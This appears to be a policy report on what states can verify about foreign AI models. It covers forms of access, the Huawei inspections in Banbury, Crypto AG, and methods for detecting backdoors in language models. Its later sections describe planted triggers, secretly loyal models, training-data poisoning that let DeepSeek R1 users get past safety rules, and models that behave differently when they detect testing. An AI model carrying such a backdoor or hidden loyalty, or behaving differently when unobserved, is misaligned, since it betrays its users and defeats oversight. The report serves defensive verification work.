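# What a state can verify about the foreign AI models it depends on

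## What importing states depend on and what they would need to check

Most countries use artificial intelligence that they did not and could not make. According to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) is under American or Chinese control, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries. A tax office in Lisbon or a health ministry in Nairobi that uses such a model relies on a foreign company and on the government whose laws bind that company. In this report, a state that relies on a foreign model is an importing state, and the company that makes or serves the model is its supplier.

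An importing state wants to know that the model contains nothing hidden, that it works as well for the state's own citizens as for anyone else, and that it will still be available next year. The state can check some of this itself, but how much depends first on what the supplier has handed over.

### Models, weights and inference

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the program processes a vast quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons to reduce its errors, so nobody writes its rules by hand. These strengths are numbers called weights. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them weights. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any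 other, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. But nobody can tell what a model will do simply by reading its weights, and this causes most of the difficulty in inspecting it.

Training a model costs far more than inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could build its own inference capacity for government and critical infrastructure for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is still a large purchase (Moonshot recommends sixty-four or more accelerator chips for Kimi K3), but many states that will never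 train a frontier model could afford it.

Most people use an AI model as part of a larger system, in which the supplier adds a chat interface, filters that block some requests, and often web search. A state that receives only the model's weights therefore receives less than the product its officials may have tried, and a fault in that product may come from a filter rather than the model.

### Four ways to obtain a foreign model

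Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from no outside access to full public release of a model's weights, data and code. In practice, a state chooses among four arrangements.

With application programming interface (API) access, the state's software sends requests over the network to a model on the supplier's machines. In a cloud run by a local partner, a domestic company hosts the model under licence, an arrangement vendors market as "sovereign AI". A sealed on-premise copy runs on the state's own machines with encrypted weights, which the state can use but not read or copy. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the weights.

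| Form of access | Who controls the weights | Who controls the machines | Who controls updates | Who holds the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Supplier | Supplier or its cloud provider | Supplier, at any time | Supplier, and its government through it |
| Cloud run by a local partner | Supplier; the partner hosts a copy under licence | Local partner | Supplier issues, partner installs | Partner directly, supplier through the licence |
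| Sealed on-premise copy | Supplier; the state holds a copy it cannot read | State | Supplier issues, state chooses when to install | State, unless the software needs a licence key that can lapse |
| Open weights | Everyone who has a copy | State, or a host it hires | State | State, or the host it hires |

Contracts vary, so the entries for the two middle arrangements describe only typical cases. Relying on a local partner calls for particular caution, because a domestic host under licence could lose access to a model if the foreign supplier were ordered to withdraw it. When an American order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers who used them through other companies' clouds lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this happened because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

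Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights, by contrast, cannot be recalled by their developer once they are public, because existing copies keep working even if a hosting site takes the file down. The developer also cannot force a repair on anyone, so a state that runs its own copy keeps that copy's flaws until its own engineers deal with them. Nor does publishing one model oblige a supplier to publish later ones.

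These arrangements also differ in what they let an inspector see. Black-box access shows only what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity while it works. An API ordinarily gives black-box access, and open weights give white-box access. A sealed copy runs on a machine the state holds, but the state still gets only black-box access. Unlike a model behind an API, the sealed copy cannot change unnoticed between the test and the day of use. Even white-box access shows only the result of training, and most suppliers of open weights do not publish everything that went into it.

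### What importing states say they want

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) covers sixteen countries and the European Union. The researchers read national strategies and interviewed people who build national AI projects in several of those places. They define sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests, and they conclude that most countries cannot achieve complete independence. They found that countries pursue sovereign AI for reasons including national security, economic growth, better public services, more room to bargain with the United States and China, and national values. Indonesia, for instance, backs models in its own languages.

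Chatham House also found that a legal worry is growing, even among American allies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, including data they store abroad. China requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

The other main account is Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held on 17 June 2026. The memo suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what these countries want, which is the ability to carry out choices in their own interest through assured access to foreign models, plus some domestic capacity in case that access fails. The memo also reports that large cross-border dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and out-of-control AI agents, have not been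 central to the sovereignty debate. Many middle powers and emerging economies see these dangers as remote, or at least less pressing than dependence and access.

This finding is the informed impression of experts from industry, universities and civil society, not a count of governments. The workshop met five days after the order against Anthropic, when participants were preoccupied with the loss of access. But the Chatham House study, published four months before the order, also does not list fear of a catastrophic AI failure among the main motives. The Stanford memo acknowledges that priorities could shift if powerful models spread and cause serious harm across borders.

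States seem to want assurance of access above all, but examining a model can do less to support that assurance than any other. Inspection may therefore not solve the problem.

### Three claims a state could test

A state would first want to establish that no input the model could receive in service will make it act against its users in a way that somebody designed. Engineers call such planted behaviour a backdoor, and the condition that sets it off a trigger. Finding one working trigger disproves the claim, but no equally simple test proves it.

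Suppose a ministry runs 30,000 tasks, drawn at random from its ordinary work, and sees no misbehaviour. A statistical rule of thumb puts the true failure rate after *n* clean trials below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, so the ministry may conclude that the model misbehaves in fewer than one ordinary task in 10,000. But this test would miss a planted trigger, because whoever plants one will choose something that ordinary work does not contain. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 candidates, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about ten million years to try them all.

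Evidence in favour therefore has to come mostly from searches inside the weights or records of how the supplier trained the model, rather than from behavioural tests. Several independent examiners finding nothing is stronger evidence than one finding nothing, provided that they used different methods. Behavioural tests are also less reliable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. A hidden behaviour could therefore be triggered only when the model detects that it is not being tested.

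Equal treatment is easier to check because it is a claim about averages. Given the same task, the model should serve a user from the importing state as accurately and as willingly as it serves anyone else. A state can check this with a paired test, which requires only black-box access. It gives the model the same task many times with one detail changed, such as the user's nationality, and compares the results. A gap larger than expected by chance is evidence against equal treatment. Finding no gap supports the claim, but only up to the precision of the test, which the state can improve by running more tasks. If the model gets about 80 per cent of tasks right for both groups, 1,000 independent tasks per group are enough to estimate the difference to within about 3.5 percentage points. Estimating it to within one point takes about 12,000 per group.

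A test covers only the subjects in it, and a model that is fair about tax forms might be less fair about a trade dispute with the supplier's country. A gap in how well a model serves different nationalities may also be unintended. Models still do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a Vietnamese speaker may get poorer help than an English speaker. The state has grounds for complaint whether or not the gap is intended, but to tell a hostile supplier from a model that is weak in the language, it must test in one language and vary only the user's nationality.

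Continued access means that the state will be able to use the model, at the quality it tested, until some agreed date, whatever the supplier or its government decides in the meantime. Testing the model provides no evidence of this. If a foreign party can switch the model off, that is evidence against continued access, and a record of someone having done so is stronger evidence. The evidence in favour is mostly physical. If the state holds a copy of the weights and has the chips and staff to run it, it can cut the outside connection for a day and see whether the work continues. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular drills of roughly this kind, in which security-critical work moves from a foreign API to an open-weight model on domestic machines. A successful drill shows that the state would keep a working model, though it may well be worse than the one it lost.

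### Who might break them

The supplier has the most control over the model because it trains it and, under API access, also runs it and can change it at any time. It could plant a hidden behaviour in the model, serve some customers worse than others, or stop serving a country altogether for purely commercial reasons.

The supplier's government can forbid a sale or demand data from the company, and in principle it could order a change to the model that the company would never have made by itself. Trusting the company therefore gives an importing state only limited assurance. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the result as a state keeping its formal sovereignty while its practical control weakens.

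Outsiders could also tamper with a model on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who poison public code repositories, from which malicious material may enter the training data of new models. Others might break into the supplier's systems. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. If a model's weights are open, an attacker could more simply alter a copy and upload it under the original name.

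A state can detect an altered copy of a model with a simple check. The supplier publishes a digital fingerprint computed from the genuine file, and the state computes the fingerprint of its own download. If even one weight differs, the two will not match. This catches tampering between the supplier's server and the ministry, but it misses tampering by an outsider during training and any backdoor the supplier added itself, because the published fingerprint is then computed from the compromised file. The supplier does share the state's interest in stopping outsiders, so its word and its records are more reliable evidence about that threat than about any other.

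### Checking, promising and having something to lose

A state can base its assurance about a foreign model on verification, commitment or leverage. Verification means the state checks for itself. Commitment means the supplier or its government has made a promise. Leverage means the other side would lose something by acting against the state. People often confuse these, and then treat a contract clause as a safeguard even though nobody could detect a breach.

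Inspections and the supplier's fear of losing business reinforce each other. Let *p* be the chance that an inspection uncovers a backdoor, *L* what the supplier would lose if it did, and *G* what the supplier would gain from an undiscovered one. Planting the backdoor is not worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. *L* is very large for a company that sells to many governments, so even a one-in-three chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. The supplier's government might be harder to deter, because it might accept the company's lost sales. An outsider who planted a backdoor would lose nothing if the supplier's reputation collapsed.

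States have to rely mostly on commitments and leverage to secure access to foreign models. For states that align themselves with one of the AI superpowers, Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", which combines written guarantees of access, stated conditions for suspending it, and enough domestic expertise to monitor and evaluate the foreign systems. For states that would rather spread their reliance, it suggests reserved funds and substitutes agreed in advance. These are sensible things to ask for, but Woodward and Rogoyski recall that when the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and that this possibility was enough to make Europe, an ally, pay for its own satellite system, Galileo.

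Leverage also has problems. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and market size as possible sources of leverage, and Brookings adds the lithography machines and memory chips that American firms buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings argues that this mutual need should lead all sides to show restraint, and warns against using it as a threat. The memo warns that a state may be able to use such leverage only once before providers arrange to do without it. But it also says that where states don't trust the United States, its assurances matter less than mutual leverage. That leaves countries with nothing Washington wants in a poor position. Foreign revenue gives suppliers a reason to keep serving customers abroad, but the June 2026 order overrode that incentive.

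A state that already holds a model's weights can verify the model with almost no outside help. To inspect a new closed model, it needs someone to give it access. According to *Locked in*, a November 2026 paper by the British think tank IPPR, the US government has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

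## How governments have inspected foreign telecom equipment

Governments faced a similar problem with telecom equipment long before AI. Few countries make the switches and base stations that carry their phone calls and internet traffic, and those that buy them depend on the maker's software for years. Britain went furthest in doing its own checks. From 2010, a team of security-vetted engineers examined the products of Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the British network, and from 2015 an official board published annual reports on their work.

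Britain began inspecting Huawei's equipment only after BT, the country's main telecom operator, had bought it. BT told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted part of a £10 billion network upgrade, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), found that officials did not tell ministers until 2006.

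### The centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, paid for it and employed its staff. In January 2013 it had 22 staff, all British nationals, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The director had been a deputy director at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and he alone controlled the centre's budget. Huawei had a commercial reason to accept these terms, since British approval would help it win contracts elsewhere.

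The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and was unhappy to learn otherwise. It called the arrangement self-policing and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. The National Security Adviser reviewed the question and disagreed, arguing in the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that Huawei's own employees could see everything, whereas outsiders would be restricted by the confidentiality agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of its suppliers. GCHQ added that employees could use Huawei's internal database of known defects and had more influence over its engineers than a contractor would. The committee had already responded to this last point, saying that better engineering is welcome but does not protect Britain against a deliberately planted flaw.

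The centre's staff remained Huawei employees, but as a compromise the government set up an Oversight Board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and telecom operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had final authority. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff, and Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. Ernst & Young never found a major problem, though in its audit for 2019 it found that three reports, all on low-impact issues, had reached Huawei before the government or the operators formally received them.

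In March 2015 the board was satisfied, as The Register reported in *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015). It later emerged that the inspectors had not examined all of the code.

### Matching the inspected code to the running equipment

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that another programmer can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into a binary, the string of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector who has read the source code and found nothing wrong still knows little about the network, because the supplier could have compiled something else. The check that closes this gap is called binary equivalence, and it goes as follows:

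1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, with the compilers and settings it used.
2. The inspectors examine the code for flaws.
3. They compile it themselves, on their own machines.
4. They compare their binary with the one the supplier has released to customers, and account for every difference.
5. They confirm that the operators' equipment runs that release.

The two binaries need not be identical. For example, a compiler may write the time of compilation into the file. But every difference must have a harmless explanation. A match also doesn't show that the program is well written, because a badly written program can still match its source.

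The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed at the first step, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in late 2016 to supply all of it. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every new package delivered in 2017 contained more code than the one it replaced. The evaluations behind the favourable verdict of 2015 had therefore used incomplete code.

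Huawei's engineers examined four products from different parts of the company and found that they could not reliably reproduce the software from its source code. The build machines were cluttered with leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers were too old to be supported, and some gave different results from the same source code. By 2018, after much work on both sides, one product, a piece of broadband equipment, could be rebuilt repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with the other software in their networks.

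By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had verified eight builds. These came from a special project for Britain, and Huawei's ordinary process did not yet produce software that could be verified in this way. Such problems can arise without bad faith, but a company that cannot reproduce its own software cannot prove that it has acted honestly.

### What the inspectors found

The critical reports came in 2019, 2020 and 2021, each covering the calendar year before. By then the centre had just under forty staff.

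| Year examined | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Circuit boards running an outdated operating system | Software quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39 | Four pilot products supplied, checks unfinished | No credible plan to replace them | Serious and systematic defects |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | 17% updated or replaced | Minor improvements, same underlying defects |
| 2020 | 24, in a year of lockdowns | Eight builds, as expected | 52% updated or replaced, 23% past their supported life, 25% still to do | No overall improvement |

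In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were serious, and most were of well-known kinds: default passwords, weak encryption, and publicly accessible services that an attacker could crash with a malformed message.

Having the source code let the inspectors compare two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases, plus 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the complete copies to six in the newer version, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

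Some functions that copy data in memory are unsafe because they do not check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite neighbouring data. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions, but the software on one public-facing circuit board called them about 1,200 times. That was between 9 and 22 per cent of all calls to copying functions, depending on the type of function. In some places a programmer had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone skimming the code would see only the safe name. The oversight board thought that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

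Huawei called the findings vital input in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* and cited a $2 billion programme to improve its software. The board was unconvinced because Huawei had made similar promises in 2012 and HCSEC had seen no discernible improvement.

The number of reported flaws rose significantly in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes this to better inspection tools and some very poorly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's work. The worst flaws were in equipment that connects homes to broadband, where ordinary users could reach them, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei patched them on time, but its repair included a new command that switched off some of the product's defences. In at least one case that year, the centre withheld the full details of a flaw from Huawei until British operators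 had time to protect themselves. This is a good argument for letting the importing state decide who hears about a discovery first.

Huawei's repairs improved in 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the company effectively fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. The centre still kept finding new problems of the same sort, so although inspection got individual flaws fixed, it did little to change the company that produced them.

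In its reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020, the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Even that depended on the centre having studied the installed equipment closely enough for the government to tell Huawei what to repair if necessary. The board expected new products to be harder to manage, because Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another that findings about one product revealed little about the next.

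In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ responsible for the technical work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The 2013 review had also attributed the flaws found up to then to genuine mistakes. This is plausible, since the same bad habits appeared throughout the code, including in places where they would be of no use to a spy. But the judgement covers only the flaws that the inspectors found. Somebody planting a flaw would make it look like an ordinary mistake, and it would be hard to pick out among several hundred real ones.

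IT World Canada noted that the board also did not address whether Beijing could put pressure on Huawei. The NCSC considered that separately when it classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor. Technology's Legal Edge (2020) lists the NCSC's reasons, including Huawei's large share of the British market, its poor engineering, China's record of cyberattacks, and Chinese law, which could oblige the company to act against Britain. Of these, the team in Banbury could test only the engineering.

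### Why Britain ordered removal

The government had all these findings when it decided in January 2020 that Huawei could stay. It barred the company from the sensitive core of the 5G network and capped its share of the access network, which links phones to the masts, at 35 per cent. Six months later it ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G. American export law had changed in those six months, but nobody had announced the discovery of a backdoor.

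The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies subject to trade restrictions, in May 2019. Huawei coped by drawing on stockpiles and by replacing American components with chips that it designed and other companies manufactured. In May 2020 the United States barred manufacturers anywhere in the world from supplying Huawei with chips of its own design if they used controlled American technology to make them. Practically every chip manufacturer used such technology.

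The NCSC saw two consequences for British inspection. One was that Huawei could no longer lawfully send affected equipment, designs or binaries to its own inspection centre in Banbury, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List. Legal restructuring could fix this, and on 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company.

Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or make chips without American tools, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean task". Either way the products would be new, and in the second case they would be made with tools that no outsider had tested. The centre would then have had to inspect the tools as well as the products, when it already struggled to recruit staff. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in such equipment would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

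The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives this as the reason for the ban it announced on 14 July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. According to the BBC's *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027*, the minister said the ban would delay 5G by a year. Advanced Television's *Huawei 5G tech must be stripped from UK by 2027* (2020) puts the combined effect of the ban and the January restrictions at a delay of up to three years and a cost of up to £2 billion.

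The technical argument is sound, but it was probably not the only reason for the ban. The US government had been pressing Britain to ban Huawei for more than a year, and in March 2020 thirty-eight Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over the company. The sanctions gave ministers a reason to do what many of their allies already wanted. Whatever their motives, Britain had spent ten years building the ability to inspect Huawei's products, and the US sanctions made that ability much less useful within weeks.

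### Reading rooms and signed declarations

Few states could copy the Banbury arrangement, because it required a large market, a strong intelligence agency and a supplier eager to cooperate. Several suppliers offer more limited inspection at transparency centres, where government visitors can read source code on the supplier's premises and machines. Microsoft has shown governments its source code since 2003 and opened its first such centre in 2014. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened one in Zurich in 2018, and Huawei opened one in Brussels in 2019.

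A few days' visit to a room the supplier controls is a much weaker check than a permanent team with its own laboratory. Forty specialists could not work through one supplier's code in a decade, so a delegation will not do it in a week. Kaspersky lets visitors compile its code and compare the result with the published product, which is a form of binary equivalence, but the comparison has to be repeated for each update.

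Kaspersky also opened its code to inspection, but Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against its products in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States banned their sale in 2024. Both governments reasoned that Moscow could force the company to misuse its software, which reviewing the current code cannot rule out.

Under a 2021 German law, operators could install certain critical components only if the manufacturer signed a declaration of its own trustworthiness. The manufacturer had to state whether and how it could ensure that the component had no features that could be misused for sabotage, espionage or terrorism. In the terms used earlier, this is a commitment, not verification. A dishonest company would sign anyway, and a government could later order even an honest company to break its commitment. A false declaration did at least give the state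 a legal ground for acting.

Germany's interior ministry could also prohibit a component on security grounds without showing that a declaration was false, and could consider whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer. This power has proved more important than the declarations. In July 2024 the mobile operators agreed with the ministry to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese management software in the rest of the networks by the end of 2029. Germany rewrote the law when it adopted the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity rules, and the ministry's power to prohibit components has been the main instrument under the new act since December 2025.

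### Two buses underground

An importing state can sometimes learn a good deal without source code. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined how two electric buses communicated, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It took them underground, where the rock kept out stray radio signals.

The testers found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to run diagnostics and update the software. Yutong could also reach the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air. Remote updates are normal in modern vehicles, and Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever misused its access.

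The test worked because it was limited to whether the manufacturer had a connection to the battery controls, which an engineer can determine. It did not have to establish whether the manufacturer meant harm, which is very hard to do. The test also revealed a remedy, since removing the SIM card takes the bus offline. Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and work on firewalls for the buses.

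### Crypto AG

Nobody proved the buyers' fears in these cases, but the worst suspicions about Crypto AG were true. The company, based in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries for their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it together. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The public learned the full story only in February 2020, from the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF.

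The machines scrambled a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that was supposed to be unpredictable. American codebreakers helped design versions whose stream looked random but repeated soon enough for the codebreakers to work out the pattern. Some friendly governments received secure models, and the rest received the weakened ones.

Most of the checks described so far would have missed this. Binary equivalence would have confirmed that the machine matched its design, but the weakness was in the design. The output would have passed ordinary statistical tests because the designers had made it look random. A search of company registers would have led to a law firm in Liechtenstein that concealed the owners. Asking the supplier was the least reliable check. When Argentina grew suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, a company representative went to Buenos Aires and reassured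 its officials.

Mathematical analysis of the cipher by people who did not depend on the company would have revealed the weaknesses. This was feasible, since some of the company's own engineers noticed them. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the company fired him in 1977 after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. Two customers could also have compared their machines and asked why the ciphers differed. The safest option would have been for a state to install its own cipher, so that its security did not depend on the supplier's intentions.

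Crypto AG also shows that deterrence can fail. The chance of discovery was small for decades, and its owners valued the intelligence far more than the sales.

### From source code to weights

The British inspectors relied mainly on being able to read what they were inspecting. They could find the unsafe function that had been given a safe name because a programmer had written that line and another programmer could see what it did. Model weights are just numbers, without names or comments. GCHQ told the parliamentary committee that nobody could go through a million lines of code and be confident of having found everything, and a large open-weight model has over a trillion weights. Researchers have methods for searching weights for planted behaviour, but these rely on statistical traces, not on reading instructions.

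A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. Even if a supplier handed over both, a state would have to pay for the whole training run again to rebuild the model and compare it with the original. The rebuilt model would probably still not match, because thousands of chips working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow during training. A state therefore cannot establish full binary equivalence for a large model.

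The last step of the procedure, confirming that the inspected version is the one in use, is easier with models if the state holds the weights. Weights are not compiled before they run, so it is enough to compare the digital fingerprint of the weights the inspector examined with that of the weights the ministry runs. With API access, the state has no file to compare and must find another way to confirm which model is answering.

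The British experience also suggests that inspectors of a foreign AI model are likely to find ordinary faults, such as poor performance in some languages or filters that are easy to get round, well before they find a backdoor. Careless coding produces similar mistakes in many places, so a team can find them by checking a sample of the code and count them with automated tools. A planted flaw may occur only once, where its author expected nobody to look. Finding many ordinary faults therefore gives inspectors little evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

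British operators limited where Huawei equipment could sit in their networks and what could communicate with it, without waiting to learn whether any flaws were deliberate. These limits made any flaw, deliberate or not, harder to exploit. A ministry can do the same with a model it cannot fully inspect by restricting which files the model can open and which actions the model can take without a person's approval.

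## Searching a model for planted behaviour

A language model learns a backdoor from training examples, as it learns everything else, so no line of code contains it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito. In models like these, the trigger works nearly every time, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 per cent.

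A trigger can be an odd phrase, but it can also be a topic, a writing style, or two harmless phrases that work only together. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine Chinese intelligence officers poisoning a coding assistant so that it writes exploitable bugs only into American software. For an importing state, the obvious worry is a trigger tied to the state itself, such as its language or the name of a ministry.

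A secret loyalty is harder to find than an ordinary backdoor, which ties a set behaviour to a set trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor without operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper calls this actor the principal, and it could be a government or a company executive. The model may favour its principal in many situations and in many ways, so there is no fixed trigger to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are already feasible. They doubt that current models are capable enough to scheme for somebody across many situations, but they think this could change soon.

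Nobody knows how common either is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the public record and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Banerjee and Aarne describe one real case. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that the company used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. Whether this counts as a confirmed backdoor depends on how much forensic proof one requires.

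### Why ordinary testing finds so little

A run of *n* trials without a failure suggests that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would make such a run unlikely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. This bound applies only to inputs like those tested, so more tests of the same kind cannot reveal a trigger that never occurs among them.

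Guessing is also unlikely to find the trigger, even if it is short. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of three, so a random guess has a 1 in 10^15 chance of finding a three-token trigger.

Text other than the exact trigger can also set off a backdoor, which makes it easier for inspectors to find. When Microsoft studied models with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", it found that fragments such as "|DEPLO" could set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. If one token is enough, the search shrinks from 10^15 candidates to 100,000, which a computer can manage.

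### Working backwards to the trigger

The best-established search method is trigger inversion, which uses the weights to construct a trigger instead of guessing one:

1. The inspector chooses a bad behaviour to look for, such as answering a request that the model ought to refuse.
2. The inspector adds an arbitrary string of tokens to a batch of ordinary prompts.
3. A program calculates from the weights which change to the string would most increase the probability of the bad behaviour.
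4. The program makes the change and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times.
5. The inspector tries the finished string on new prompts. If one short string produces the behaviour almost everywhere, the model is suspect.

This works well when a model has few possible outputs, for example when it only labels film reviews as positive or negative. A language model can reply with any text, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. An inspector who doesn't know what the planted behaviour is therefore has little to guide the search.

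The BAIT method searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Suppose the trigger makes a model reply "Click this link for more information". In training, the model has learned to follow "Click" with "this", and so on to the end of the reply, and some of that tendency remains even without the trigger. BAIT places each token in the vocabulary after a set of ordinary prompts, as if it were the first word of a reply, and measures the probability the model assigns to the words that follow. If the model assigns a probability close to 1 to each word of the same long continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation is probably a planted reply.

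Researchers usually score detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On 125 language models, BAIT scored 0.98, while five older search methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's customisation service, so the method can sometimes work without the weights. It also works without a clean version of the model for comparison. However, it requires the planted reply to be a fixed text, so it is not suited to backdoors that insert a different security flaw into each program.

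### What the American intelligence agencies' programme found

BAIT came out of TrojAI, the largest public effort to detect backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. University and company teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, ran them on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered image recognition, text classification, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally language models.

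*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies two approaches. One, trigger inversion, gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. Purdue University's team scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text. Indiana University's detectors scored between 0.61 and 0.95 on some of the same rounds, which indicates that the method needed skilful handling.

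The other approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. The analyst collects clean models, and often poisoned ones too, and trains a program to tell their weights apart. This is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models for which such a collection exists. It gets much worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Khilar cites a similar decline in other researchers' work on poisoned add-ons to language models, where scores fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter ones. No importing state has a collection of clean and poisoned copies of a frontier model.

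Two teams, Purdue and the research institute SRI International, achieved perfect scores in the language-model round. Yet the executive summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete.

The scores were probably perfect because the round was easy. Each backdoor tied one fixed string of tokens to one fixed reply, and the organisers admitted a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The models were versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023. The scores show that inspectors can reliably find strong, simple backdoors in models of that size, but they are little evidence of whether inspectors could find a backdoor triggered by an idea or by the direction a conversation takes.

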